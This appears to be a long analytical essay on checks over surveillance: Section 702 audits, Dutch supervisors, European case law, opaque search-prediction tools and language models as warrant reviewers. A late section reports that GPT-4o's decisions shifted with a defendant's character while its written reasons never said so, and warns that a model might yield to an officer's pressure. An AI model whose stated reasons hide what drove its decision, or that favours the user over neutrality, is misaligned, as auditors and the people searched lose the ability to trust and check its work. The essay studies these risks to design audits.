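Under Section 702, an FBI lawyer approves each search for information about an American, and two offices audit it afterwards. An inspector general, the FISA court, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and committees of Congress also have some role in overseeing the program.

Most of these overseers depend on the same records. The inspector general's review relied on the legal conclusions of the National Security Division rather than assessing individual searches, and the division had reviewed the searches that the FBI logged. The FISA court can't watch the searches directly and learns of violations when the Justice Department reports them. In the Page case, four judges in succession similarly relied on one account from the FBI.

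The auditors also belong to the executive branch. The National Security Division, like the FBI, is part of the Justice Department, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that this amounts to "self-policing". The division's record is better than that suggests. Its lawyers found the mass searches before 2021, reported them to the court, and recognized the problem with the filter. But their independence depends largely on professional habits and a duty to report to judges, and the department's leadership can change.

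Several of the other checks have weakened. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, created in 2020, became one of the two offices that audit every search for an American, but it consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that the office would become part of another division and lose its assistant director's post, and the assistant director resigned the next month. President Trump fired all three Democratic appointees on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that the board now has one member and needs three to conduct oversight business. The board's staff report on Section 702 came out without a vote by a full board.

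The 2024 law also made the Justice Department's audit duty temporary, whereas a court's power to refuse a warrant doesn't normally expire. The duty to audit every search was to end by April 20, 2026, or earlier if the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own auditing process.

Searches about politically sensitive people show the limits of an audit that checks only for the required approvals. These searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, even though the total number of searches was still low. The deputy director's approval is the main safeguard for many of the sensitive searches. The law bars political appointees from approving them, but the FBI classified Dan Bongino, who came from outside the bureau to become deputy director in March 2025, as a career appointee. The inspector general found no violation of the ban. An auditor can confirm that the deputy director approved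 a search, but the compliance figures don't show whether someone in that job is independent enough to refuse one that the president's allies want.

GAO (2026), the auditing arm of Congress, found that the FBI also relied on employees to report their own violations in assessments, an early form of inquiry. It found that the bureau knew this probably undercounted violations but had not examined whether other tools could find the unreported ones.

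The FISA court has done better than most of these bodies at forcing changes. Under Section 702, the judges relied on auditors for facts they could not get themselves. The auditors could not impose consequences, but the court could refuse to approve the program, which gave the FBI a strong reason to fix the problems the auditors found.

### The lapse of Section 702 and the fight over renewal

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, but Congress passed two short extensions while it argued about changes. The Intercept (2026) reported that when Congress agreed to the second extension on April 30, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised Senator Ron Wyden that they would ask for the March opinion to be declassified within 15 days. The opinion did not appear, and the law lapsed on June 12.

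The surveillance continued anyway because court orders already in force remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need an order based on probable cause for each target whose communications it collects in the United States.

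The program therefore keeps running under a secret opinion that criticized it. Significant FISA court opinions are supposed to become public within 180 days, so this one was due by September 13. In October, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. On November 24, the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion.

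After the midterm elections, the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to do this before the new Congress arrives in January. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026) objected in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program if Congress waited. More than 25 civil society groups also opposed the plan in a November 12 letter. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defense bill.

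Supporters of the program argue first that the law does not require a warrant. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares looking through Section 702 data to a tax investigation. The FBI does not need a warrant to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority, because the government already holds them lawfully. On this view, looking through the data is not a new search, and the FISA court has agreed four times.

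In 2019, however, the federal appeals court in New York held that searching the data is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment from collecting it. It sent Agron Hasbajrami's case back to the trial court, which ruled that the FBI should have had a warrant. That ruling, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes as the first of its kind, is now on appeal. The tax comparison also seems weak on one point. A taxpayer sends the return to the government, whereas an American who writes to a cousin abroad has sent the government nothing, and nobody has considered whether there were grounds to read that American's messages.

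The practical argument against requiring warrants is that they would slow down intelligence agencies, which must act fast. Supporters also stress the program's value. According to the oversight board's staff, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA. This is good evidence for collecting foreigners' messages, but it has little bearing on whether the FBI should need a warrant to look for an American in them. The staff's more relevant claim is that such searches helped avert threats to life and to critical infrastructure, but most of the evidence for it is classified.

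To meet the practical objection, the 2024 warrant proposal made exceptions for emergencies, for people who consented (such as a possible victim) and for identifying the targets of cyberattacks. The FBI could also have checked whether the database held anything about a person before applying for an order, which it would have needed only to read the contents.

The fall in searches has made this proposal easier to carry out, because judges could handle the number run in 2025. The FBI ran about 2,300 searches for Americans a week at the 2022 rate and about 143 a week at the 2025 rate. The 2025 figure is lower than the number of warrant applications that Utah's judges received, and many of the FBI's searches would have found nothing or fallen under an exception.

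The main problem with a warrant requirement is probably that it would prevent many of these searches, rather than the work it would add. FBI agents tend to run them at the very start of an investigation, to find out whether there is anything to suspect, and they usually couldn't show probable cause at that stage. Supporters of the searches think losing them would leave the country exposed. Critics reply that the Fourth Amendment is meant to stop the government from reading people's messages to see if they have done anything wrong. Better audits could not settle this disagreement, which is about how much suspicion the FBI should need.

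### The Dutch supervisor who can stop an operation

The Netherlands moved in a similar direction in 2024 but gave its auditors more power. Under a law that took effect in 2018, a minister must approve the most intrusive methods of the two Dutch intelligence services, such as hacking and tapping internet cables. An independent board, the TIB, then checks whether the approval was lawful, and the operation can't start if the board finds that it wasn't. Most of the board's members must have experience as judges. A separate committee, the CTIVD, later reviews what the services did. Before the 2024 change, it could only make recommendations in most of its oversight work.

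The services complained that this was too slow for tracking state-sponsored hackers, who can move to a new server within hours. A temporary law, in force since July 1, 2024 and set to last four years, relaxed the prior check for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs. The board still approves the start of a hacking operation, but if the hackers switch to another server, the services can follow them without returning to the board. The board also no longer assesses the technical risks of these operations in advance.

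In exchange, the CTIVD got binding powers. It can monitor an operation while it is under way, and order the services to stop it and destroy the data they collected. The minister can appeal either body's decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

The Dutch arrangement is stronger than the American one in two respects. The CTIVD is not part of the services or the ministries that direct them, and it has a legal right of access to the services' systems. A supervisor who can inspect the database is much more likely to find something like the FBI's filter than one who waits for a list of logged searches. The supervisor can also act within days, while the American auditors have up to 180 days.

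Even so, Bert Hubert, the board's technical expert, resigned in 2022 over the plans because they would remove much of the technical review he had joined the board to do. An order to stop an operation can come too late to prevent harm, for example if the services have already damaged an innocent company's server by breaking into it to reach a hacker.

When an operation needs prior approval, an overworked board delays it, but when a supervisor has to step in to stop it, an overworked supervisor lets it run. Replacing prior approval with later supervision therefore shifts the risk of understaffing from the intelligence services to the people they investigate. A government that makes this change ought to pay for more supervisors, though the vacancies at the FBI's auditing office suggest that it may not.

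A useful evaluation of the Dutch law would record how often the CTIVD stopped an operation, how long each one had already run, and whether the board would have refused it beforehand. If the CTIVD stopped few operations, that would be as hard to interpret as Utah's low refusal rate.

### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

The Netherlands, unlike the United States, must also satisfy the European Court of Human Rights. The court has dealt with the choice between judges and other overseers since *Klass v. Germany* (1978), in which five German lawyers challenged a law on secret surveillance. Under the law, a minister ordered surveillance, but had to end it at once if a three-member commission declared the order unlawful or unnecessary. In practice, ministers usually asked for the commission's consent beforehand.

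The judges wrote that abuse is so easy in this field, and so dangerous to democracy, that it is "in principle desirable to entrust supervisory control to a judge". But they unanimously upheld the German system, because the commission and a parliamentary board that also supervised the surveillance were independent of the people carrying it out and had enough power to control them. A judge was only one way of providing that independence and authority. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about Tampa's court clerks six years earlier.

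In later cases, the court made clear that a politician's approval is usually not enough. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the justice minister authorized surveillance by an anti-terrorism unit. The court found a violation, partly because a member of the government could not provide the necessary independent check.

Requiring a judge's approval is not always enough either. Russian law required it for wiretaps, but in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) the court found that the judges often did not see the material behind a request or test whether the suspicion was reasonable. The security services also had direct connections to phone networks, so they could listen without showing anyone an order. The rules prohibited phone companies' equipment from logging the interceptions, which the court said made it impossible for supervisors to discover wiretaps that no judge had approved. The FBI's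 filter was a much smaller problem, and nobody has shown that the FBI designed it to evade the rules, but it also left auditors without a log to check.

The closest European case to Section 702 is *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), about the bulk interception of internet traffic. The European Court of Human Rights held that a body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must authorize such a program from the start. Britain had violated the European Convention on Human Rights by having ministers authorize its program. But for search terms tied to an identifiable person, the court accepted approval inside the agency, provided that someone other than the person using the term checked the reasons objectively and the agency carefully recorded them.

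By that standard, the FBI might not need a warrant for each search. The FISA court is independent and approves the program every year, and an FBI lawyer checks the written reasons for each search. The unlogged searches would be harder to defend, because no one approved or recorded them. This is an inference, since the European court has not ruled on Section 702, and the case concerned bulk interception rather than the collection of chosen targets' messages.

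The Dutch temporary law also looks defensible under these precedents, since an independent board still approves operations at the start and an independent supervisor can end them. It is harder to say how far the services may depart from what the board approved before they need to ask again. Following the same hackers to a new server seems a modest step compared with breaking into the systems of people who merely share that server.

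The court has been stricter when a later remedy would be useless. In *Telegraaf Media v. the Netherlands* (2012), the Dutch security service had used its powers against two journalists to find out who had leaked its files to them. The court held that an independent body should have reviewed the use of those powers in advance, because nothing done afterwards can restore a source's secrecy once the government knows the name. Dutch law now requires a court in The Hague to approve surveillance aimed at journalists' sources before it begins.

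## A detector that is accurate but gives no reasons

FBI employees who search Section 702 data for an American have to write down the facts behind the search, and an auditor can later dispute them. Software might find contraband very reliably without giving any facts to dispute. In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) imagines such a tool, the Contraband Detector, which uses more than a hundred variables to pick out homes that probably contain illegal weapons. Early versions were right 30 percent of the time. It is now right about 80 percent of the time, and the data scientists who audited it expect it to improve. It displays only an address, and the officers don't know which variables mattered.

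One day the tool displays an apartment on Court Street in New York, and the police ask a judge for a warrant based only on the tool's record. Should the judge sign? If so, it is hard to see why anyone needs the judge, since the tool could issue the warrant itself.

The audit would be hard to do because auditors can't tell whether a flagged home contains a gun unless someone searches it. If they relied on homes that police had searched with ordinary warrants, they would test the detector only where there was already reason for suspicion. A fair test would require many searches based only on the detector's flags, before anyone knew how accurate it was. But suppose the auditors have overcome this problem and the detector is right 90 percent of the time.

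### Probable and plausible

Brennan-Marquez would still refuse the warrant. He distinguishes a probable claim, which is likely to be true, from a plausible one, which explains the known facts better than the alternatives do. The two usually go together, but a claim can be one without the other. For example, a teenager with heart palpitations and unusually long, thin limbs reads about Marfan syndrome, a disorder that affects two or three people in 10,000. He probably doesn't have it, but it would explain what he has noticed, so he has good reason to call a doctor.

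Suppose 80 percent of homes that use ten times the average amount of electricity contain drug factories. The occupant of a particular home might instead be a keen cook or run a server in the basement. A judge who knows only the electricity figure can't compare these explanations with the criminal one.

Brennan-Marquez argues that the 80 percent figure is not enough for probable cause, even if it already allows for the cooks and the servers, because probable cause has never been only a matter of frequency. The police must be able to explain why the facts suggest a crime, and a judge must be able to examine that explanation. The judge asks whether it makes sense, is more convincing than the best innocent account, and respects other legal limits, such as the ban on racial discrimination.

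Courts used to keep searches roughly accurate by making officers explain themselves, so nobody had to decide whether judges demanded explanations for the sake of accuracy or for some other reason. A machine that predicts well without explaining anything makes that decision necessary. Many critics of police algorithms object mainly to their mistakes, and Brennan-Marquez warns that this objection gets weaker as the algorithms improve. If accuracy is all that matters, machines may soon have to supervise the judges.

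### The tavern, the airport and the dog

Brennan-Marquez finds support in several Supreme Court decisions. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern whose owner they suspected of selling heroin. They patted down every customer and found heroin on Ventura Ybarra, who was playing pinball. The Court held that Ybarra's presence in the tavern did not give police probable cause to search him. Brennan-Marquez thinks the Court would have ruled the same way even if a study had shown that 51 percent of the tavern's weekday afternoon customers were connected to drugs.

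Brennan-Marquez says much the same about *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), in which an anonymous caller reported that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. The Court held that police could not frisk the man on that tip alone. Brennan-Marquez doubts that the Court would have ruled differently if 60 percent of such tips in the area were accurate.

Both are guesses about evidence that nobody offered. The justices may simply have thought that the police had not shown that a crime was likely enough, and Brennan-Marquez accepts that one can read the opinions that way.

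*United States v. Sokolow* (1989) fits his theory better. Andrew Sokolow spent more than 20 hours flying from Honolulu to Miami and back for a visit of about 48 hours. He checked no luggage, paid in $20 bills, seemed nervous and appeared to be using a false name. The Court agreed that each fact was consistent with innocent travel but upheld the stop because of how they fitted together. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found crack cocaine and about $700 in a car with three men, and arrested all three when nobody would say whose drugs they were. Joseph Pringle argued that this left only a one-in-three chance that the drugs were his. The Court answered with a story in which the men were probably in business together, and so avoided saying whether a one-in-three chance would have been enough.

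Drug dogs are a problem for this theory, because they don't give reasons either. Brennan-Marquez replies that an officer sees the dog alert and can judge whether something went wrong. A federal court in Arkansas rejected an alert by a well-trained dog, mostly because of sweltering heat and unfamiliar conditions. The Contraband Detector works from records, away from the scene, and gives the officer no such clues.

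Probably the more important difference is that drugs cause a dog to alert, while the detector reacts to facts about the people in the home. A good dog will stop alerting once the drugs and their smell are gone. But if the residents sold their gun this morning, the detector might well still display their address this afternoon.

### What explanations protect besides accuracy

An unexplained alert may rest on a reason that the police should not use. The detector might rely heavily on religion, membership in a political group, or a zip code that closely tracks race. Brennan-Marquez argues that a judge should examine such a search more closely even if the variable predicts weapons well. Gang membership may well predict bad character, but in *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the Supreme Court objected when prosecutors used a man's membership in a racist prison gang against him at sentencing, because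 they had shown only his abstract beliefs.

Explanations also limit whom the police can choose to search. If the detector listed 1,000 homes, all equally likely to contain weapons, the police would probably search only some of them, knowing that a judge would approve any they chose. Customs officers with writs of assistance had a similar freedom to choose.

The public may also want to know what kind of offender the tool finds. Some illegal guns belong to people involved in street crime and others to people who oppose gun registration on principle. A tool could be 90 percent accurate while finding only one of these groups, and the public could not tell which one from the accuracy figure.

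Brennan-Marquez adds that people should have some idea of what conduct might lead to a search. This seems the weakest of his points. In his example, police search a woman's apartment for evidence of a gambling ring because neighbors reported a stream of visitors. The visitors had come to parties her brother held while she was away. She gets an explanation afterwards, but he concedes that she could hardly have predicted the search.

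Rules and audits could achieve several of these aims without explaining individual alerts. A court could make the police search the 1,000 homes in random order. Auditors could report what kinds of people the detector finds and whether it flags members of one religion unusually often. But rules and audits could not consider what Brennan-Marquez calls the "other side of the story". Because the occupants are absent, the judge has to imagine their best innocent explanation and compare it with the police account. The judge can't make that comparison when the police provide only an address and a percentage.

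He concedes that most decisions about suspicion involve none of these other values, and he can imagine automation being appropriate for those. He also concedes that insisting on explanations may make policing less precise. But he sees a difficulty in automating even the easy cases, because nobody can be sure in advance which ones they are. This is a serious problem with an opaque detector, since the variable that makes a case sensitive may be hidden.

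### Berman's objection to statistics alone

Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, agrees that suspicion must be reasonably accurate, but argues that "no level of statistical likelihood is sufficient" to justify a search.

Berman compares two kinds of evidence about a blue bus that ran a driver off the road. The first is only that the Blue Bus Company owns 80 percent of the city's blue buses. The second is a witness who identifies the bus as the company's and is right 80 percent of the time in such conditions. If the witness is wrong, we look for a reason, such as darkness. If we relied on the ownership figure and blamed the wrong company, there is nothing to explain, because we always knew that others owned 20 percent of the blue buses. Berman thinks a search needs the second kind of evidence, which gives police a reason to choose this person rather than another.

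DNA evidence complicates her position. She suggests that some of it may be reliable enough to count, and that computer models might one day be as reliable. If so, a high enough likelihood may be sufficient by itself. Her argument is stronger if DNA counts for another reason she gives, which is that a person's DNA is normally at a crime scene because the person left it there. That explains the evidence by its cause, as a smell explains a dog's alert, and a model based on correlations would not gain such an explanation by becoming more accurate.

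She gives three reasons for requiring individual suspicion:

- **Privacy and dignity.** The government should have to distinguish a suspect from everyone else before it intrudes. This is partly a concern about searching innocent people, and an accurate detector would do well on that count.
- **Autonomy.** People should face a search because of what they have done, not because they resemble others who broke the law. They can also defy predictions about themselves. This is a strong objection to software that predicts future crimes, but weaker here, because the gun is either in the apartment already or it isn't.
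- **Procedural justice.** People are entitled to reasons that they can understand and challenge. This counts most heavily against the detector, since nobody can dispute a reason that nobody knows.

Berman also points out that two equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. In a comparison of 500,000 credit files, 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points among the three main US credit bureaus. Police might therefore search a household only because their department bought one model instead of another. Utah's judges also differ, but a judge who refuses a warrant can say what was missing.

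### Simmons's case for measured predictions

Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, starts from the fact that magistrates already make predictions when they read an affidavit and estimate the odds that a search will find evidence. They have relied on experience and common sense, partly because nobody had the tools to measure how accurate their predictions were.

The usual assumptions often look weak when someone checks them. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted an officer's testimony that a stop took place in an area known for heavy drug dealing. In crime data, that police district ranked in the middle of Chicago's 25. Officers often testify that drug dealers tend to be armed, but government figures show that 8.6 percent of people convicted of dealing had a gun with them at the time. Judges have never said whether that rate is high enough to justify a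 frisk.

The reasons officers give for suspicion can also be made to fit almost anyone. New York officers gave "furtive movements" as a reason for 42 percent of their stops. When asked in court what this meant, one officer gave examples that included changing direction and stuttering. About 12 percent of the city's stops led to an arrest or a summons, and 1.5 percent of frisks found a weapon.

These were street stops, which require less suspicion than a warrant and which no magistrate approves beforehand, so they are better evidence about unreviewed explanations than about warrants. The federal warrant files that Gulati, Knight and Levi studied looked much better, though those records are too vague to be strong evidence. But the New York figures do show that an explanation can mean little when nobody tests it.

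Simmons cites a review in a psychology journal which found that statistical predictions were, on average, about 10 percent more accurate than human judgments. The review did not test police searches, so the gain could be larger or smaller there. If there is a gain for warrants, the police would search fewer innocent people.

He also thinks software would make bias easier to find. He imagines an officer who stops a young Black man and gives three reasons: the neighborhood has a lot of crime, the man put something in his pocket, and he walked away. The officer doesn't mention the man's race, age or clothes, and may not realize they mattered. A court can't measure how much they influenced the stop. Before the police searched anyone, a judge could see how much weight the software gave each factor.

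Simmons names three obstacles. The first is discrimination, which can enter through the variables or through police records that reflect past bias. He would correct the records or use other sources, such as surveys of crime victims. Surveys would help with burglary but not much with illegal guns in closets, since possession has no victim to report it.

The second is individual suspicion. He accepts that police could not arrest everyone in a building even if 60 percent of them had drugs. He proposes building a suspect's own conduct into the program, or treating its result as one factor among several. An opaque detector's result would be hard to weigh alongside the officer's other evidence, such as a purchase of ammunition, because a judge couldn't tell whether the detector had already counted it.

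Third, courts would have to put a number on probable cause. Simmons says no legal doctrine prevents this. That seems too optimistic, since the Supreme Court refused to do it in *Gates*, but the Court could change its mind. A public number would at least let people argue about whether it was too low.

All of this depends on transparency. Simmons wants judges to understand exactly how the algorithms work, not just that they work. He would therefore have difficulty accepting the Contraband Detector too. He admits that algorithms tend to become harder to understand as they become more accurate, so the machine he defends may have to be less accurate.

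### Ninety percent without reasons or fifty percent with them

The law professor Jane Bambauer, whose views Berman describes, comes closer to accepting the detector. She would treat a search as individualized if searches of that kind succeed often enough and burden few enough innocent people. Her example is a reliable study showing that 60 percent of Harvard dorm rooms contain drugs. A detector that is right 90 percent of the time would do much better.

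In an invented example, the detector is right 90% of the time, while officers who can give a coherent reason for every search are right only half the time. In 1,000 searches, the detector finds weapons in 900 homes and sends police into 100 innocent ones, while the officers find weapons in 500 homes and enter 500 innocent ones. For each home where they find a weapon, the officers disturb nine times as many innocent households as the detector does.

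Brennan-Marquez and Berman have to accept those 400 additional searches of innocent people's homes. Those searches do serious harm, and a family whose door the police have just broken down may not care that the officer had a coherent theory.

Good stories can also be too persuasive. Berman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that 85 percent of a city's taxis were green and 15 percent blue. A witness who was right 80 percent of the time said that a blue taxi had caused an accident. People put the chance that it was blue at 80 percent, but the correct answer is 41 percent, because most taxis are green. They came much closer when told instead that green taxis were involved in 85 percent of accidents, perhaps because this suggested a story about bad drivers. Berman takes the experiment as evidence that people reason through explanations.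 It also suggests that a magistrate may believe an officer's account far more than the odds justify.

People who would accept the detector have to tell 100 innocent households that they were simply "one of the 10% of cases where we will be wrong". They also have to accept that a judge can do little to limit the search, because the detector gives only an address, not which room or whose belongings to search. When a dog alerts at a suitcase, by contrast, officers know where to look, as Brennan-Marquez points out.

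The number of searches matters as well. An officer needs time to build a case against one home, but software could list thousands in an afternoon. If police used the detector for 5,000 searches instead of 1,000, they would find weapons in 4,500 homes and enter 500 innocent ones, as many as the officers did. With more searches than that, the detector would disturb more innocent people than the officers did, despite being more accurate. Some people would think the exchange worthwhile. Accuracy figures can't show whether it is, just as they couldn't show how large a geofence should be, and a magistrate who sees one application at a time would struggle to judge.

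If a judge refuses the warrant, the police could still treat the alert as a lead, investigate the address and apply again with what they find. If nine in ten flagged homes really do contain illegal weapons, ordinary police work should turn up evidence at many of them. The new affidavit should still disclose the alert, so that the judge knows how the police came to suspect this home. Investigating would take time, and the police would fail to seize some weapons. For most gun cases, that seems acceptable if it gives the judge evidence to examine. Waiting would be much harder to defend if the detector had flagged a bomb, though the police might then be able to search without a warrant under the emergency exception.

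### Reasons written by software

One possible solution is to have software write the missing explanation. Suppose it reports that the occupant of the Court Street apartment bought ammunition, has no gun license and often sees a man convicted of selling weapons. A magistrate could consider innocent explanations and ask the police to confirm these claims. If the claims are true and amount to probable cause, the magistrate can issue the warrant based on them, and how the detector found the address matters less.

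But the facts might have had nothing to do with the alert. The detector may have flagged the apartment because the occupant belongs to a gun-rights group, while the second program picked out a more acceptable reason from the records. The magistrate would then read a coherent explanation without learning the real reason. For Brennan-Marquez's purposes, that could be worse than no explanation, because a judge who sees only an address at least knows that the reason is missing.

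Auditors could test for this by removing the ammunition, the missing license and the convicted friend from the data and running the detector again. If it still flags the apartment, those facts were not needed for the alert. They could then restore the facts, remove the group membership and see whether the alert disappears. Nobody can test a police officer this way, for instance by rerunning the stop in Simmons's example with a white suspect to see whether the officer would have driven past. Human explanations can also be excuses that people think of afterwards, so it would be unfair to reject software's reasons merely because they might be excuses too.

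Berman doubts that even detailed reasons from a model would be enough. The model can use only the information it receives, and some of what matters to a judge, such as a person's intent, is hard to put in a database. She also notes that the explanation may be that someone chose one model over another.

An accurate account of how a hundred variables combined might run to many pages and mean nothing to a magistrate, and Brennan-Marquez would reject a tool whose results are too complex for a person to trace. A short account is easier to read but more likely to leave out what mattered. A court could accept only reasons that are short enough to examine and that make the alert disappear when auditors remove them. Many of the detector's correct alerts would probably fail that test. In many of the cases that passed, an officer who knew the same facts could have written an ordinary affidavit.

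## A language model in the reviewing judge's place

Suppose the police write ordinary affidavits, stating facts that anyone can examine, but a language model reads them in place of a judge. Language models are programs, like those behind ChatGPT, that learn to write from large amounts of text. The model grants or refuses each warrant within seconds and gives a paragraph of reasons, and auditors check its decisions later. No person outside the police reads the application before the search.

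Judges in Los Angeles and Riverside counties were testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos, a much more modest role than taking the judge's place, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). They used it mainly in civil cases, and the courts were still deciding whether to allow it in high-stakes criminal ones.

Sheriff's officers in Stanly County, North Carolina, already have a program called Your Honor that checks a draft warrant application before the magistrate sees it, according to *For the affiant*, a help page for the officers. The program marks each part green, amber or red and lists questions the court might have. The sheriff's office calls it "a checklist, not the magistrate".

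Such a program would have to pass the test that the U.S. Supreme Court applied to Tampa's court clerks in *Shadwick* before a state could make it the magistrate. Whoever issues a warrant must be neutral and detached, and able to decide whether there is probable cause.

### Following the law more closely than judges do

The Court presumed, without asking for proof, that the clerks were capable. That presumption might not extend to warrants to search a home or a phone, which the clerks had no power to issue. But supporters of a language model could offer test results as evidence that it is capable, which Tampa never did for its clerks.

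The best-known results come from an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn first ran on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The case was a war crimes appeal. A senior officer had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his support specifically at the crimes.

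Some participants received an earlier decision that favored upholding the conviction, and others received one that favored reversing it. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant's character, which was not supposed to affect the legal question. In one version he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he ridiculed the tribunal.

Posner and Saran ran the model 25 times on each of the four combinations. It followed the precedent more closely than the judges did, and the defendant's character had little effect on its decisions. The judges were influenced more by the defendant's character than by the precedent. When the precedent favored conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction all 25 times, compared with about 40 percent of the judges. Only about eight judges saw each combination, so that percentage is rough.

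A newer model, GPT-5, did even better on a more ordinary case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave it a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The judges had to choose between Kansas law, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which has no cap. GPT-5 chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since only 31 percent applied it although the law called for it in 46 percent of their cases.

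Posner and Saran do not conclude that the models are better judges. In the war crimes case, GPT-4o decided much as the law students did, and few people would want students to replace experienced judges. Judges may also depart from a rule to avoid an unjust result, such as leaving a badly injured woman with only a third of her damages.

That defense of the human judges is weaker for warrants. A judge who stretches the law to let police search the home of a repellent suspect is not correcting an injustice, and a reviewer who ignored the suspect's character would be an improvement.

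A better reason for caution is that probable cause is a loose standard rather than a clear rule. In the accident case, half the versions used a clear rule, the law of the state where the accident happened. The others used a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters treated the state where both people lived as the correct answer under that standard, but Posner and Saran doubt that it always is. GPT-5's perfect score may therefore show only that it chose the most obvious reading. An affidavit about an informant and some suspicious visitors may have no obvious reading.

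### Tests on police stops

Neither experiment involved a warrant application. Abrams and Choi came closer by studying 41,332 police stops of pedestrians from 2014 to 2024 that attorneys had classified. They trained a language model to identify illegal stops from officers' written accounts. Its accuracy was 88 percent overall and 95 percent on the three quarters of cases where its confidence was highest.

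These figures imply that the model was right only about 67 percent of the time on the remaining quarter of cases, since 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 67 is about 88. A reviewer matters most in those cases. But the model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, so a court could let it handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person.

The 88 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the stops were illegal. If 15 percent were (an invented number), a program that called every stop legal would be right 85 percent of the time. The test also measured agreement with attorneys, not whether the officer's account was true, and it concerned reasonable suspicion, not probable cause.

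Other studies test only parts of the job. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024), a model read court opinions about traffic stops and listed the facts judges weigh, such as unusual nervousness or an implausible account of a trip. *Magis-Bench* (2026) gave 23 models questions from Brazil's entrance exams for judges. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 6.97 out of 10, and newer models would probably score higher. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on warrant affidavits.

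Still, capability is unlikely to be the main obstacle for long. Models have improved quickly, and *Shadwick* demands much less than a perfect score.

### Who buys, configures and updates the reviewer

In *Shadwick*, the Court said that detachment requires "severance and disengagement from activities of law enforcement". The Tampa clerks met this requirement because they worked for the municipal judge. A program would not meet it just by having no personal or career ties to the police, because it also matters who uses the program. If Stanly County's sheriff used Your Honor to issue warrants, the arrangement would be much like the one in *Coolidge*, where police captains signed warrants for their colleagues, even if the program's decisions were excellent.

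A court that bought its own automated reviewer would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but the company selling it might have others. A contract that paid the company for each approval would create the same incentive as the $5 fee in *Connally*. A flat fee would be better, but a company that also sold report-writing software to the police might still favor them because they were its largest customers.

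Somebody also has to write the instructions that define the model's job, and small changes to them can affect its answers. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. The defendant's character then influenced its answers, although its written reasons never mentioned this. Yet when they told it to take sympathy into account as a judge, it still didn't. So whoever configures a reviewer could unintentionally change what influences its decisions, and an auditor who read only its reasons might not notice.

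Updating the model carries a similar risk. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, tended at one setting to do the opposite of what the precedent advised. If a court had certified GPT-4o and then accepted an automatic upgrade to GPT-4.1, it would have switched to a very different reviewer without deciding to. The court should therefore control which version it uses and repeat the whole test before changing it.

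Independence also requires some resistance to pressure from the applicant. UNC School of Government (2026) warns North Carolina's magistrates that applicants sometimes want a magistrate to be "on their side". Companies generally build chatbots to help the user, and here the only user is the officer. Auditors could test whether the model yields to such pressure by submitting the same facts with and without a plea for quick approval.

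Even a well-run system might fail because a program holds no public office. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa*, the Court associated the word "magistrate" with a public officer and wrote that the case "would have presented different considerations" if the clerk had been entirely divorced from a judicial position. A state could reply that its chief judge issues every warrant and merely uses the program as a tool. But the chief judge would be ratifying the program's conclusions without reading the applications, which *Gates* does not allow.

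### The searches that never happen

Suppose the model receives 1,000 applications and grants 980, and police find what they were looking for in 784 of the resulting searches, or 80 percent. Auditors can't tell whether the 20 refusals were right, because no search followed.

If all 20 blocked searches would have been fruitless, the success rate without any reviewer would have been 78.4 percent, so the model raised it slightly. If all 20 would have found evidence, the rate without a reviewer would have been 80.4 percent, and the model only blocked good searches. The auditors would see the same 80 percent in both cases.

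Researchers call it the selective labels problem when earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges with an algorithm that predicted whether defendants would miss court if released before trial. The researchers had records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City, but could not observe whether the jailed defendants would have missed court if released.

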